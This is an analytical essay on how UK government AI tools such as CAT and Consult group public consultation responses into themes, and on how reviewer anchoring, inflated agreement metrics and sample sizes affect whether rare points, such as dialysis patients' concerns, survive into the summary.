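The Department's argument is weaker when it relies on confidence intervals to convey the uncertainty in its percentages. CAT calculates these by drawing 1,000 random resamples from the mapped answers and recounting each theme. As the Department acknowledges, this captures sampling uncertainty, which is how much a figure would vary with a different but comparable set of answers. It doesn't capture mapping errors, because every resample uses the same marks. For a theme marked on 10% of 25,600 answers, the interval would run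 from about 9.6% to 10.4%. If the model had missed one in five real mentions, the correct figure would be 12.5%, far outside the interval. If it had missed every mention, as with the dialysis theme, the interval would run from zero to zero. CAT's users also see its evaluation results, which are a better guide to mapping errors.

Mapping also affects what people read later. Officials who write the summary read answers to find representative quotations, and they are likely to look among the answers marked with each theme. They may never see an answer with the wrong marks. Ten missing marks make little difference to a theme with 5,000 mentions, but they could remove nearly all the evidence for a golden insight with 12. A researcher checked the mapping for the driving test consultation, but only for the main themes, so the good result is only weak evidence that the golden insights were mapped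 accurately.

Reviewers found errors that matter to individual contributors. They said CAT sometimes "read too much between the lines", assigning a theme without enough evidence, and sometimes got "the wrong end of the stick", for example by misreading whether a contributor was for or against something. Mapping checks also catch omissions. According to the Department, reviewers who checked Consult's mapping for the water review added new themes to around 12% of answers.

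A mapping check can be useful without covering every answer. In the Scottish pilot, reviewers' changes were heavily concentrated on a few themes, so a sample from each theme should quickly show which themes the model handles badly. The sample should include answers the model did not mark with the theme, since checking only marked answers would not reveal where the model missed it. Requiring a check of this size would be reasonable even where a full review is optional.

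The theme review carries a risk because people can delete themes as well as add them. CAT's users removed some they considered irrelevant or too specific. A theme about one hospital unit's appointment policy could easily look too specific to an official trying to shorten a list of themes about buses. Once a theme is deleted, responses won't be mapped to it. Users recorded their reasons for changes, so a second person can check the deletions.

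### What the summary can drop

Officials can still leave out a theme that was kept in the mapping when they write the summary, with or without AI. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the water review, asked people to name their top priority for the water system, and 361 people explained an answer of "other". Its summary lists only the five most common themes in these explanations, the fifth of which appeared in 9% of them. Readers can't tell what the sixth theme was, or whether it also came close to 9%.

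This kind of omission is among the easiest to find, since someone can compare the draft summary with the theme list and ask why any theme is missing. The published descriptions of Consult and CAT don't include a separate step for this comparison. CAT's users write the report themselves and read some of the answers as they write, so they have a chance to notice a gap. Comparing the summary with the theme list would not reveal an argument lost inside a broad theme, as happened in the fracking case.

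### Other places to put people

Officials can also write their own list of themes before using the AI's. In a consultation on rail reform, Department for Transport officials read the submissions to identify themes, then checked their list against CAT's. Their first reading didn't depend on the AI's list, which could then reveal themes they had missed. This takes more work at the start, and people usually write their list from a small subset of answers. The Department's guidance recommends 100 to 200.

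Another approach is for people to read every submission as well as using AI. Staff did this in the Australian consultation on high-risk AI, and the OECD records that they also compared the results with a non-AI analysis. It lists overly general AI outputs among the risks they had to manage. DSIT's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* (2025) says that staff in a smaller UK exercise on digital exclusion also read every submission in full, while using Consult and another AI tool, Redbox.

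That exercise had 800 submissions, and the policy team trusted the AI's mapping, but writing the full report still required reading every submission, according to the Incubator for AI's *Insights*. A theme records only that someone raised a subject, and the people writing the report also needed to know what that person said about it. Even with every submission read, DSIT states that its public summary does not reflect every point each contributor made.

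For much larger consultations, some teams divide the submissions and give only some of them to people. The Independent Water Commission received 50,114 submissions, more than 96% of them through four organised campaigns. It used Consult to help identify themes in the answers that followed its questionnaire. Many water companies, regulators and environmental groups instead sent long documents in their own formats. Policy experts analysed these individually, which was manageable because only 164 submissions came by email or post. The team dealt separately with campaign submissions that didn't match its questions. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* also describes a separate approach to bulk submissions coordinated by organisations.

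Long, evidence-heavy documents deserve an expert reader, and AI themes would lose much of their detail. But dividing submissions by format favours organisations with the staff to write such documents. A dialysis patient who fills in the online form depends on the AI to pick up their point, even if it is as important as anything in a water company's report. DSIT's consultation on children's social media use came closer to dividing submissions by content, because Consult flagged evidence-rich answers and officials read those that fitted no theme. CAT has an optional setting that can flag personal experiences, disability perspectives or technical expertise. Either method gives individuals a better chance of reaching a human reader, provided the model identifies what is important in their answers.

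### Human in command

All these designs assign people to particular steps. In a 2026 article for the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), *No Walkovers*, Rowena Rodrigues, a researcher at the consultancy Trilateral Research, argues for giving people a broader role in human rights impact assessments. In these assessments, an organisation works out how its activities might harm people's rights. Rodrigues rejects the "human in the loop" model for this work, saying that limiting people to reviewing AI outputs would undermine accountability. In Rodrigues's "human in command" model, people define the scope and criteria of the assessment, take part in every stage, can override the AI, and remain responsible for the result.

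The argument also applies to consultations, since AI summaries can leave out affected people in both settings. Rodrigues warns against excluding the views of vulnerable groups because they appear statistically insignificant, which could happen to the 40 people who mentioned dialysis. A person in command of a consultation analysis would decide what counts as a separate theme, which submissions need a human reader, and when to reopen the list of themes. That would help with omissions that the reviewer of a single step can't fix, such as a missing theme that a mapping reviewer notices but has no power to add.

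Rodrigues doesn't test whether this arrangement finds more omissions, and involving people at every stage leaves open how much time each stage should get. A department could name one official as responsible for the whole analysis and still give that official an hour to approve it. The choice between review points therefore remains, because each one can catch different omissions:

| What people review | What they can catch | What they can't catch |
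|---|---|---|
| A subset of submissions, before any AI themes exist | Themes the AI would miss, if they appear in the subset | Points made only in the other submissions |
| AI themes with examples of each | Unsupported, unclear or overlapping themes | Most missing themes, since the AI's themes determine the examples |
| AI themes beside a random sample | Missing themes that are common enough to appear in the sample | Most rare themes |
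| The long list before merging | Distinct points that merging would hide | Points the AI never extracted |
| A sample of the mapping | Wrong and missing marks, and missing themes if reviewers can reopen the list | Rare errors outside the sample, and omissions from the summary |
| The summary beside the theme list | Themes the writers dropped | Missing themes, and arguments or evidence lost inside a broad theme |
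| Long submissions from organisations | Detailed arguments and evidence in those documents | Points made only by individuals using the form |
| Every submission in full | Any omission, if the reader notices it and can correct the analysis | Points that tired or hurried readers overlook |

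## Having reviewers read before they see the machine's answer

Officials who reviewed themes from Consult or CAT could usually see the AI's list while they decided what was missing from it. The rail reform team was an exception because it read the submissions first. The order matters because people who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it. This tendency also affects how to interpret the published accuracy figures, since several come from people correcting a tool's output rather than working without it.

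### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured it with a simulated flight task, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a button press. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give bad advice, but that the gauges and map were always right.

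For six of the events, the aid gave no alert. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). For six other events, the aid's advice contradicted the instruments, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Skitka calls it an omission error when a person misses something because the aid missed it, and a commission error when a person follows wrong advice without checking it. If a reviewer makes an omission error in a consultation, the point the machine missed will also be missing from what the minister receives.

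The students didn't trust the aid blindly, since on average they thought it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. The aid improved their overall performance from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. Anyone judging by that total would have recommended the aid, even though the students missed events they would almost always have caught without it. An F1 score for people and AI working together could hide a similar loss behind an overall gain.

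Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also tested two remedies. Training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors, and two-person crews missed as many events as people working alone. A second official looking at the same screen may therefore add little protection against omissions. The 41% figure doesn't apply to consultation reviewers, because the people in the study were also steering with a joystick. Alberdi et al. (2009) also caution that "over-reliance" covers several mechanisms, and that training or new procedures won't address all of them.

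Anchoring is a related problem that affects even people who do check. The first answer they see pulls their judgement towards it, especially if it is plausible, as a language model's list of themes usually is. An official who reads a dialysis patient's submission after seeing the theme "difficulty using the app" may notice the complaint about the app and feel that the list has covered the submission.

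### Experiments with language models' labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) report the closest experiment to theme mapping in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They recruited 410 crowd-workers to label passages from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccine decisions in New York, using themes that community workers had drawn up. Some participants saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as a text list, as a text list that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the answer options. The highlighted version is the most like Consult, whose reviewers see its themes and change them with tick boxes.

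Each participant worked under only one of these conditions, so the researchers could compare labels for the same passages with and without suggestions. Participants took the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. When the researchers treated the assisted labels as the correct answers, the model's measured performance rose, although the model had not changed. In most of the assisted groups, participants also felt more confident and thought they understood the community's concerns better.

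The experiment used crowd-workers and older models. Officials who know the policy might resist wrong suggestions better, but newer models' mistakes may be harder to spot. On the theme list itself, Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Choi and colleagues in which analysts listed different topics depending on whether they had seen a language model's list.

Seeing a model's answer can also help. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how to label speakers' attributes in several languages, had annotators make their own judgements before they saw the model's. The team found that the model had caught some examples that people had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. If the annotators had seen the model's labels first, the team would have had no independent human judgements to compare them with.

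Some teams show reviewers the machine's answer first. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), which tested models at labelling emotions in text, two annotators corrected the model's labels on 40 passages. They agreed with the model and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then tried a blind round, but returned to the correction procedure for another 160 passages. Because the annotators could see the model's labels as they corrected them, the 70% to 80% doesn't show how often they would have chosen the same labels on their own.

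### CAT's blind and live results

In the Department for Transport's blind tests of CAT, researchers and crowd-workers drew up themes and mapped answers without seeing CAT's output. In the live pilots, officials and social researchers corrected what CAT had produced, and the Department scored CAT against the corrected version.

| Measure | Blind tests | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Questions used to test themes | 11 | 32 |
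| Recall of main themes | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Precision of main themes | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Answers used to test mapping | 9,098 | 720 |
| Recall of mapping | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Precision of mapping | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| F1 of mapping | 0.75 | 0.93 |

In the blind tests, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes on the human lists (75%), with a range of 57% to 85% across questions. Its precision was low because half of its themes matched nothing on the human lists. The Department says these could be points that people missed, points they thought too minor to include, or hallucinations. It didn't establish which, because a language model did the matching.

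The gap between the two columns looks like anchoring. It is largest in precision, because people working alone often didn't make the marks that CAT made, while people correcting CAT left nearly all of its marks in place. Recall in the mapping hardly differed, so if anchoring caused the gap there, it mainly led people to accept marks they wouldn't have made themselves. In the theme list, which matters most for omissions, a quarter of the themes that people found working alone were missing from CAT's list, compared with a tenth when people started from that list.

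Other explanations are possible. CAT's extra themes and marks may have been right, and people may have recognised this once they saw them. People and CAT can also divide up a subject differently without either being wrong. A blind test counts some of these differences as errors, but a reviewer who starts from a good list has no reason to rewrite it.

The two sets of tests also used different data. Most of the answers in the blind tests came from crowd-workers recruited to write them, while those in the live pilots came from real consultations and surveys. The Department upgraded the model and improved the method before two of the four live pilots, and thinks this probably explains their higher scores.

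The rules for deciding what counted as a match also differed. In the blind tests, a language model with an F1 of only 0.8 judged whether two themes expressed the same point. In the live pilots, only an entirely new theme counted as one that CAT had missed. If officials substantially reworded a theme to include a lost argument, that lowered CAT's precision but not its recall. But the Department counted a theme as wrong if its title had changed, even when the description hadn't.

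One consultation, on a national transport strategy, appears in both sets, so comparing its results removes some of these differences. CAT's recall averaged 0.75 on the consultation's three blind questions and was 0.84 on the 19 questions in the live pilot. This gap is nine percentage points rather than 15, which suggests that model upgrades or different data account for some of the overall difference. Anchoring or the different matching rules could still explain the rest.

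The live figures also leave out anything the reviewers overlooked. In the driving test consultation, officials added no main themes to CAT's lists, so its recall was 1.00. The Department says that with human review, the chance of extracting every "true" main theme approaches 100%, but the live pilots counted only the themes on the reviewers' approved list as true.

The reviewers did more than approve what they saw, though. In a survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine, recall was 0.77, which means officials added about three of the 13 final themes. In a consultation on ports, each question had only about 34 answers, and officials who read all of them alongside CAT's list found no main themes to add.

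A small comparison within the evaluation shows how much the procedure might matter. The Department measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. On one blind question from the transport strategy consultation, kappa was 0.77 between two of its researchers and 0.60 between CAT and a researcher. On the Kharkiv question, where reviewers corrected CAT's marks, kappa was 0.75 between people and 0.92 between people and CAT. CAT agreed with people less than they agreed with each other on the blind question, but more when they saw its marks first. Each comparison used only 50 answers, and the questions differed.

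The best evidence for CAT comes from eight other blind questions, for which three crowd-workers mapped every answer. On all eight, agreement between CAT and the crowd-workers was slightly higher than agreement among the crowd-workers. This supports the claim that CAT maps about as well as trained crowd-workers when people have written the theme list.

### Why Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other

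The largest evaluation of Consult used the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on health and disability benefits. In two rounds, 125 reviewers checked Consult's mapping of 87,738 answers. Two people separately reviewed each of 17,000 answers in the first round, and one person reviewed each of the other 70,738 in the second. Reviewers in the second round left Consult's marks unchanged on 73% of answers, and Consult's F1 against their marks was 0.816. In the first round, the two reviewers of each answer gave identical marks 65% of the time, with an F1 of 0.710. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult's mapping was at least as good as a human process.

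That conclusion doesn't follow, because both reviewers began from Consult's marks. Suppose two people separately edit the same draft mapping of 100 answers, and each changes 20 of them. If their choices are independent, their changes will overlap on about four answers (20% of 20).

| What happens to the answer | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Both leave it alone | 64 |
| Only the first reviewer changes it | 16 |
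| Only the second reviewer changes it | 16 |
| Both change it | 4 |

Each reviewer agrees with the draft on 80 answers. They agree with each other on the 64 that both left alone, plus at most the four that both changed, for a total of 64 to 68. The draft will therefore seem closer to each reviewer than the reviewers are to each other. If each reviewer leaves a share *p* of answers unchanged, and *s* is the chance that two people who both change an answer make the same change, then:

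agreement between reviewers = p² + (1 − p)² × s

When *p* is between one half and one, this is lower than *p* even if *s* is 1. If *p* is 73%, as it was for Consult, and reviewers edited independently, agreement between them would be 53% to 61%. The actual figure was slightly higher, at 65%, perhaps because some of Consult's mistakes were obvious to both reviewers. However, the 73% and 65% come from different rounds.

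This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the draft is right. Two people who changed 20 answers at random without reading any would produce the same table. A shared omission even raises the agreement, since Consult and both reviewers would agree on all 40 dialysis submissions if all three omitted the same point.

The order can reverse if a draft has many mistakes that both reviewers correct in the same way. This may have happened in the same evaluation, when the Incubator tested Consult on answers from an organised campaign. In the first round, Consult's F1 was 0.46 against one set of reviewers and 0.42 against the other, slightly below the reviewers' F1 of 0.48 with each other. In the second round, Consult's F1 was 0.86, but each answer had only one reviewer, so there was no agreement between reviewers to compare it with. The Incubator took the two rounds together as a sign that Consult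 matches and may surpass the usual agreement between people.

Reviewers saw Consult's marks in both rounds, so anchoring alone can't explain why its score nearly doubled. The policy team had given more feedback on the themes between the rounds of the main evaluation, and different answers or more practice may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, the headline comparison of 0.816 with 0.710 is unreliable because it sets agreement between people in one round against the tool's score in another.

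In the second round of the main evaluation, reviewers added 19,047 marks and removed 6,498, so they thought Consult left themes out about three times as often as it wrongly included them. This shows that people can correct omissions when they have the submission in front of them and the right theme is on the list. We don't know how many more marks they would have added if they hadn't seen Consult's first.

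### The Scottish and water evaluations

The Scottish evaluation wasn't blind either, because the experts edited Consult's marks instead of making their own. DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced that experts had "manually reviewed every response too", which sounds like an independent reading. The experts left Consult's marks unchanged for 60% of answers, and its F1 was 0.76. The Incubator for AI had no second reviewer for comparison, but cited an earlier test in which two people's marks had an F1 of 0.81 when compared with each other.

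For the water review, the UK government reported F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 between Consult and two groups of experts, and 0.74 between the groups. It didn't say whether the experts had seen Consult's marks first. It also reported that Consult agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. These two percentages aren't comparable, because Consult had two chances to match. If it matched each group 60% of the time, independently, it would match at least one of them 84% of the time.

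### Tests for bias

Having reviewers start from the tool's marks also weakens tests of whether it treats some groups worse. In the benefits consultation, Consult's F1 was 0.819 for people who said they had a disability or health condition and 0.815 for people who said they didn't, and the Incubator for AI found no evidence of bias. But if Consult failed to mark a point in disabled people's answers and reviewers didn't notice, the omission would count as correct.

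CAT's test was better on this point because people had matched answers to themes without seeing CAT's results. The Department for Transport compared F1 scores across 3,612 answers by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language, and found that these characteristics explained almost none of the variation. Scores were about 0.01 lower for people whose main language wasn't English, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This partly eases the Consultation Institute's worry that models misread non-native speakers. However, the contributors came from an online research panel and probably found writing easier than some people who reply to consultations. Only seven had no formal qualifications. The test also used theme lists written by people, so it couldn't show whether CAT's own lists leave out some groups' concerns.

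### How to run a blind-first review

Before seeing the tool's output, each reviewer reads a random sample of submissions alone and writes down every distinct argument, along with any evidence offered for it. The fracking minister's officials left out this kind of evidence. The team then saves a read-only copy of these lists before opening the AI's themes.

The next step is to compare the two lists. If a theme is only on the reviewers' list, the AI may have missed it, and someone should search the other submissions for the same point. If a theme is only on the AI's list, it may come from submissions outside the sample, or it may be a misreading. Running the AI again won't settle which. *AI-Assisted Thematic Analysis in a Quality Improvement Evaluation* (Manansala, 2026) describes a study by the family medicine researcher Elena Broaddus in which AI consistently identified two themes that subtly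 misrepresented the interviews. Broaddus says the themes didn't distort the results because the team knew the data thoroughly and audited the AI's output.

The reviewers' list shouldn't automatically take precedence over the AI's, because officials bring their own expectations to what they read. Scottish reviewers told the Incubator for AI that a list based only on the submissions helped them avoid projecting those expectations. They later concluded that they had changed the AI's themes too much. Many answers they had labelled "Other" would have fitted themes on the AI's original long list. A sensible rule is to keep every theme from either list unless someone records a reason for dropping it and the submissions that support that reason.

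Blind-first review also works for the mapping. The tool can hide its marks on a random selection of answers, have reviewers mark them from scratch, and then reveal its own marks, which gives a fair score for the tool. If the team randomly assigns the remaining answers in the sample to reviewers who see the marks first, the difference between the two scores measures anchoring. This comparison avoids the differences in data and models that make CAT's results hard to interpret. Having two people mark some of the hidden answers separately would provide the human comparison that the benefits evaluation lacked.

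The record should include the AI's original list, the lists reviewers made before seeing it, the final list and the reason for each change. CAT's users already write down these reasons. With the reviewers' original lists, a department could also report how many of the final themes only people found and how many only the AI found, which would show whether the human reading made any difference.

### Planting omissions to test reviewers

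If reviewers add nothing to the AI's list, there may have been nothing to add, or they may not have looked hard enough. A planted omission helps to distinguish the two, much as the silent aid did in Skitka's experiment. Before the reviewers open the list, a colleague removes a theme known to be in the submissions, such as difficulty using the app in the bus consultation, and checks that the reviewers' sample includes it. The colleague then sees whether the reviewers notice the gap, and puts the theme back before the mapping begins. To test a mapping check, the colleague can remove correct marks from some answers and count how many the reviewers restore.

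Attention checks can't replace having reviewers read first, because people can understand a task and pay attention to it while still following the machine. Schroeder and colleagues mixed two simple questions into each participant's task to test understanding. Participants failed 11.6% of these checks, and the rate didn't differ significantly between those who saw AI suggestions and those who didn't, even though the suggestions strongly affected the labels participants chose.

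The test needs a fair number of planted omissions to be informative. If reviewers find all ten of ten, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If they find all 30 of 30, the upper limit is about 10%. Removing ten themes from a list of 16 would make the test absurd, but a team can remove one theme per question and pool the results. The benefits consultation had 17 questions, so this would give 17 omissions. At the mapping stage, a team can easily plant 30 omissions because there are thousands of marks to choose from.

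Even a perfect result would somewhat overstate how well reviewers catch the AI's omissions. The colleague can plant only omissions that someone already knows about, and if these come from the AI's list, they are points the model was able to find. The points it missed may be rarer or more oddly worded, and so harder for reviewers to find too. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also look more carefully than usual, which is good for that consultation but makes the result a poor guide to untested ones. The published CAT, Scottish and benefits evaluations include no test of this kind.

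### What reading first costs

For CAT, this should add only modest work, because reviewers already read a random sample. They would have to write their own themes before comparing them with the machine's. For Consult's reviewers, the reading would also be new. At the average pace of CAT's users, 160 minutes per 100 answers, one person would need about 45 hours to read 100 answers to each of the benefits consultation's 17 questions. Even if writing themes from scratch doubled that to 90 hours, the evaluation already had 125 reviewers.

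Blind mapping may not be slower than correcting the AI's marks. In the New York part of their experiment, Schroeder and colleagues found that participants took an average of 54 seconds per passage without GPT-4's suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them. Those who saw suggestions also had to answer a short question about them, which may explain the difference, but the suggestions didn't produce the time savings the researchers had expected. Participants chose among only seven main themes, though, and suggestions might save more time with a long list.

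Settling disagreements could take longer than the reading. CAT's users often wanted to discuss a change with a colleague, which sometimes took significant time, and comparing two independent lists will produce more to discuss. Scottish officials found each round of revising themes as hard as the last. Departments can avoid some of the delay by starting to read before the consultation closes, as the Department for Work and Pensions did when it generated themes early. They would then need to add a sample of late submissions, in case these raise different points.

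A department that switches to blind checks should also expect its published accuracy to fall, even if the tool is no worse. CAT's mapping had an F1 of 0.93 when people corrected its marks and 0.75 when they worked alone. Officials may be reluctant to publish the lower number, especially if another department still reports figures from checks that aren't blind.

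## Deciding how many submissions to read

Reviewers who read submissions before seeing the AI's list of themes can record only the themes that appear in their sample, so its size and make-up limit what they can find.

### The chance of seeing a theme

Suppose a share *p* of submissions mention a theme. A submission picked at random lacks it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them all lack it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore:

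chance that the theme appears at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing an idea at least once, a reviewer needs to read roughly 3 ÷ *p* submissions, where *p* is the share of submissions that contain the idea. Researchers who plan interviews use the same formula. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (Weller, Vickers and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an idea that one person in five would mention, which has a 95% chance of coming up at least once in 14 interviews.

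The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole. The exact numbers are lower when it isn't:

| Share of submissions with the theme | Formula | Out of 1,000 | Out of 20,000 | Out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 57 | 59 | 59 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 450 | 589 | 596 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 950 | 2,781 | 2,950 |

If 5% of submissions raise a theme, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the consultation receives 1,000 submissions or 100,000. Sampling therefore works even for huge consultations if officials only want the common themes. It works less well for rare themes, because the number of people with an unusual problem may not grow with the consultation. If 40 people out of 1,000 mention dialysis, a sample of 71 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the same 40 are among 100,000, the sample has to be about 7,200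 for the same chance, even though their point is just as material in law.

Some qualitative researchers object to calculating sample sizes at all. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, offered a tool for calculating them because existing guidelines recommended anywhere from about two to over 400. Braun and Clarke (2016), in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, replied that the tool rests on flawed assumptions and a quantitative logic that doesn't suit exploratory research. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* adds that most qualitative research doesn't use random samples, and that people who don't mention a theme may still agree with it.

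Those last two points matter little here, because a department has every submission and can draw a random sample, and it is looking for what people wrote, not everything they believe. But *p* does depend on how finely analysts divide the subject. "Missed appointments" might appear in 4% of submissions and "lost dialysis slots" in 0.2%, so officials can't choose a sample size until they decide which of these counts as a theme.

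### CAT's calculator

The Department for Transport gave CAT's users a calculator to help them decide how many submissions to read. To build it, the team simulated 200,000 consultations, varying the number of submissions, the number of themes, and how the themes were spread among the submissions. In each one, a simulated reviewer read a random sample, and the team recorded whether the sample contained at least 95% of the themes. The team then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate how large a sample a given consultation needs.

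In the Department's example, a consultation has 5,000 submissions and 15 themes, each appearing in at least 5% of submissions. Reading 120 submissions would give a 95% chance of seeing every theme, according to the calculator.

The formula gives a similar answer. If all 15 themes are exactly at the 5% floor and occur independently, the chance of seeing them all is (1 − 0.95ⁿ)¹⁵, which reaches 95% at 111 submissions. Without the independence assumption, the number needed is at most 112, because the chance of missing at least one theme can't exceed the sum of the 15 separate chances. The Department's 120 is slightly cautious, provided the 5% floor is right.

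The floor comes from Savanta, a market research company that suggested a main theme should appear in at least 5% of responses. The Department acknowledges that the results are sensitive to it. With 15 themes in a large consultation, the formula gives 54 submissions for a floor of 10%, 566 for 1% and 1,134 for 0.5%. Doubling the number of themes to 30 at the 5% floor only raises the sample from 111 to 125. In *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, van Rijnsoever (2017) simulated 1,100 populations and also found that the average chance of observing a theme mattered more than the number of themes. This helps CAT's users, who may base their estimate of the number of themes on CAT's own list, because missing a few themes will barely change the sample size, whereas setting the floor too high will reduce it a great deal.

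A sample of 120 is much too small to check CAT's golden insights, the rare points it extracts separately. Such a sample has a 70% chance of including a theme found in 1% of submissions, 45% at 0.5% and 11% at 0.1%. In the driving test consultation, which had about 25,600 answers per question, a point made by 12 people would have a 5% chance of appearing in the sample. The Department reports a recall of 1.00 for golden insights in that consultation, which means reviewers added none. If they read samples of about this size, they had little chance of finding any that CAT had missed.

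### Reading until nothing new appears

The calculator provides only a starting point. If reviewers find themes that CAT missed, the Department tells them to keep reading until they judge that further submissions bring no new themes (saturation).

How soon this happens depends on the subject. Weller and colleagues studied 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits or things that mothers do. They estimated how many interviews it would take before the next person added less than one new item. The median was 75 and the range was 15 to 194. They suggest aiming instead for the most salient ideas, those that people mention most often or first. That suits research into what a group generally thinks, but the people running a consultation also have to find arguments that only a few people made.

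Their results also suggest that short replies make sampling harder. Ten people who listed everything they could think of produced 95% of the most salient ideas, but that fell to 53% when the researchers counted only three answers from each person. The average driving test answer was 28 words long, and nobody asked contributors what else came to mind.

An AI running out of new themes is not a reliable sign of saturation either. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) compared a trained researcher with language models on transcripts from 99 participants. One model found no new codes after 15 participants. The researcher found the common codes within 20 to 30 participants, but had to read the transcripts from all 99 to find every code on more scattered subjects, such as how realistic a virtual reality scene felt.

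Stopping after a run of submissions with nothing new is risky because such a run can happen by chance. Lawyers have a similar problem when they use software to search millions of documents for evidence. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) found that most rules for stopping such a search have no valid statistical guarantee. A safer method is to choose the size of a final random sample in advance and read all of it.

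The "rule of three", which *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) recommends to lawyers, makes the result easy to interpret. If a random sample of *n* contains no examples of something, we can be 95% confident that its share of the whole is below 3 ÷ *n*. After 50 submissions with no new theme, up to 6% of the rest could still contain one, and after 300 the limit falls to 1%.

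### Themes that readers overlook

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer notices every theme in the sample. If a reviewer notices a theme in only a share *r* of the submissions that contain it, the chance of finding it falls to 1 − (1 − *rp*)ⁿ, and the sample has to be about 1 ÷ *r* times as large to restore the original chance.

Legal document review offers some evidence on *r*. The law firm Redgrave had a 24-person team and a generative AI tool search the same 45,004 documents from an opioid archive. According to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR* (2026), the AI found 88% of the relevant documents and the team found 64%. The team used software to choose what to read, but a sample of the documents it never opened contained nothing relevant, so it had probably read most of the documents it missed and marked them as irrelevant. Ahmadia and colleagues also cite an older study in which people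 missed between 20% and 75% of relevant documents. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, including the AI tool in the Redgrave test.

The 64% figure is only an illustration, because deciding whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit is a different task from noticing a new argument. At that rate, officials would need to read 93 submissions instead of 59 for a theme that appears in 5% of submissions, and 935 instead of 598 for one that appears in 0.5%.

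Two officials are more likely to find a rare theme if they read different submissions than if they both read the same ones. Suppose each has time for 300 submissions and notices a theme in 64% of the submissions that contain it. If both read the same 300, they have a 73% chance of finding a theme that appears in 0.5% of submissions, assuming that their mistakes are unrelated. If they read different submissions, their chance is 85%. But this only works if they miss things by accident. An official who doesn't see why a late bus matters to a dialysis patient may overlook the point every time, however many submissions they read. Dividing the sample among people with different knowledge therefore helps.

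### Choosing what to read

Officials can find more rare themes in the same reading time if they choose some submissions deliberately instead of sampling them all at random. In van Rijnsoever's simulations with 101 themes, most of them rare, random sampling generally took more than 1,000 sources to find them all. Picking only sources that added at least one new theme took about 46. That comparison overstates the second method's advantage, because van Rijnsoever didn't count the rejected sources, and an official usually has to read a submission to know whether it contains anything new. Officials can still use information they already have to decide where to look.

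The simplest method is stratified sampling, which divides the submissions into groups and takes a random sample from each. Suppose 300 of 20,000 contributors are patients or carers, and a fifth of them raise the same problem. That is 60 people, or 0.3% of the total, so a simple random sample would need nearly 1,000 submissions for a 95% chance of including at least one of theirs. A random sample of 14 from the patients and carers would give the same chance.

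Organised campaigns are a strong reason to sample this way. In the water review, where more than 96% of submissions came through four campaigns, a random sample of 120 would have included only about five others. Officials can read each template once and sample the rest, including anything people added to a template. It also makes sense to take separate samples of very short submissions and those by non-native English speakers, since models may misread them, and of very long submissions, since they can contain many arguments. When one contributor has information nobody else has, such as the hospital that runs the dialysis unit, van Rijnsoever's approach is to treat that source as a group of one, so officials always read its submission.

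Ahmadia and colleagues consider simple random sampling sufficient for most legal reviews, and would stratify only if there is a specific reason to expect groups to differ. In consultations there usually is such a reason, because a policy affects some people much more than others. But analysts can't pool the samples to estimate how common a theme is unless they adjust for the groups they over-sampled.

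Officials can also read more of the outliers, the submissions that differ most from the rest. CAT has an optional step that flags these, and officials can also find them using coverage scores, which compare each submission with the official summary. Suppose 20 of 20,000 people raise a point, and software flags 1,000 submissions as unusual, including ten of those 20. Officials would then need to read 258 of the flagged submissions, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of seeing the point, compared with 2,781 chosen at random from all 20,000. Reading the outliers won't help if the software flags none of the 20, so officials still need to read a random sample too.

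### The elusion test

Another good place to look is among the submissions to which the system assigned no theme. Lawyers run a similar check, called an elusion test, on documents that software has discarded as irrelevant. They read a random sample, and the share that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate.

Software can miss many relevant documents even when the elusion rate is low. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The software discards 900,000, and 5% of those are relevant. It therefore misses 45,000 relevant documents, and recall is only 55%.

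The test also can't find mistakes outside the discarded pile. In the Redgrave study, an elusion test put the team's recall at 100%, but a blind check of documents from the whole collection put it at 64%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by a consultant who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that judges in lawsuits over Uber and over insulin prices refused to let defendants rely on elusion tests alone. The judges required samples of the documents reviewers had marked relevant, those they had marked irrelevant, and those left unread.

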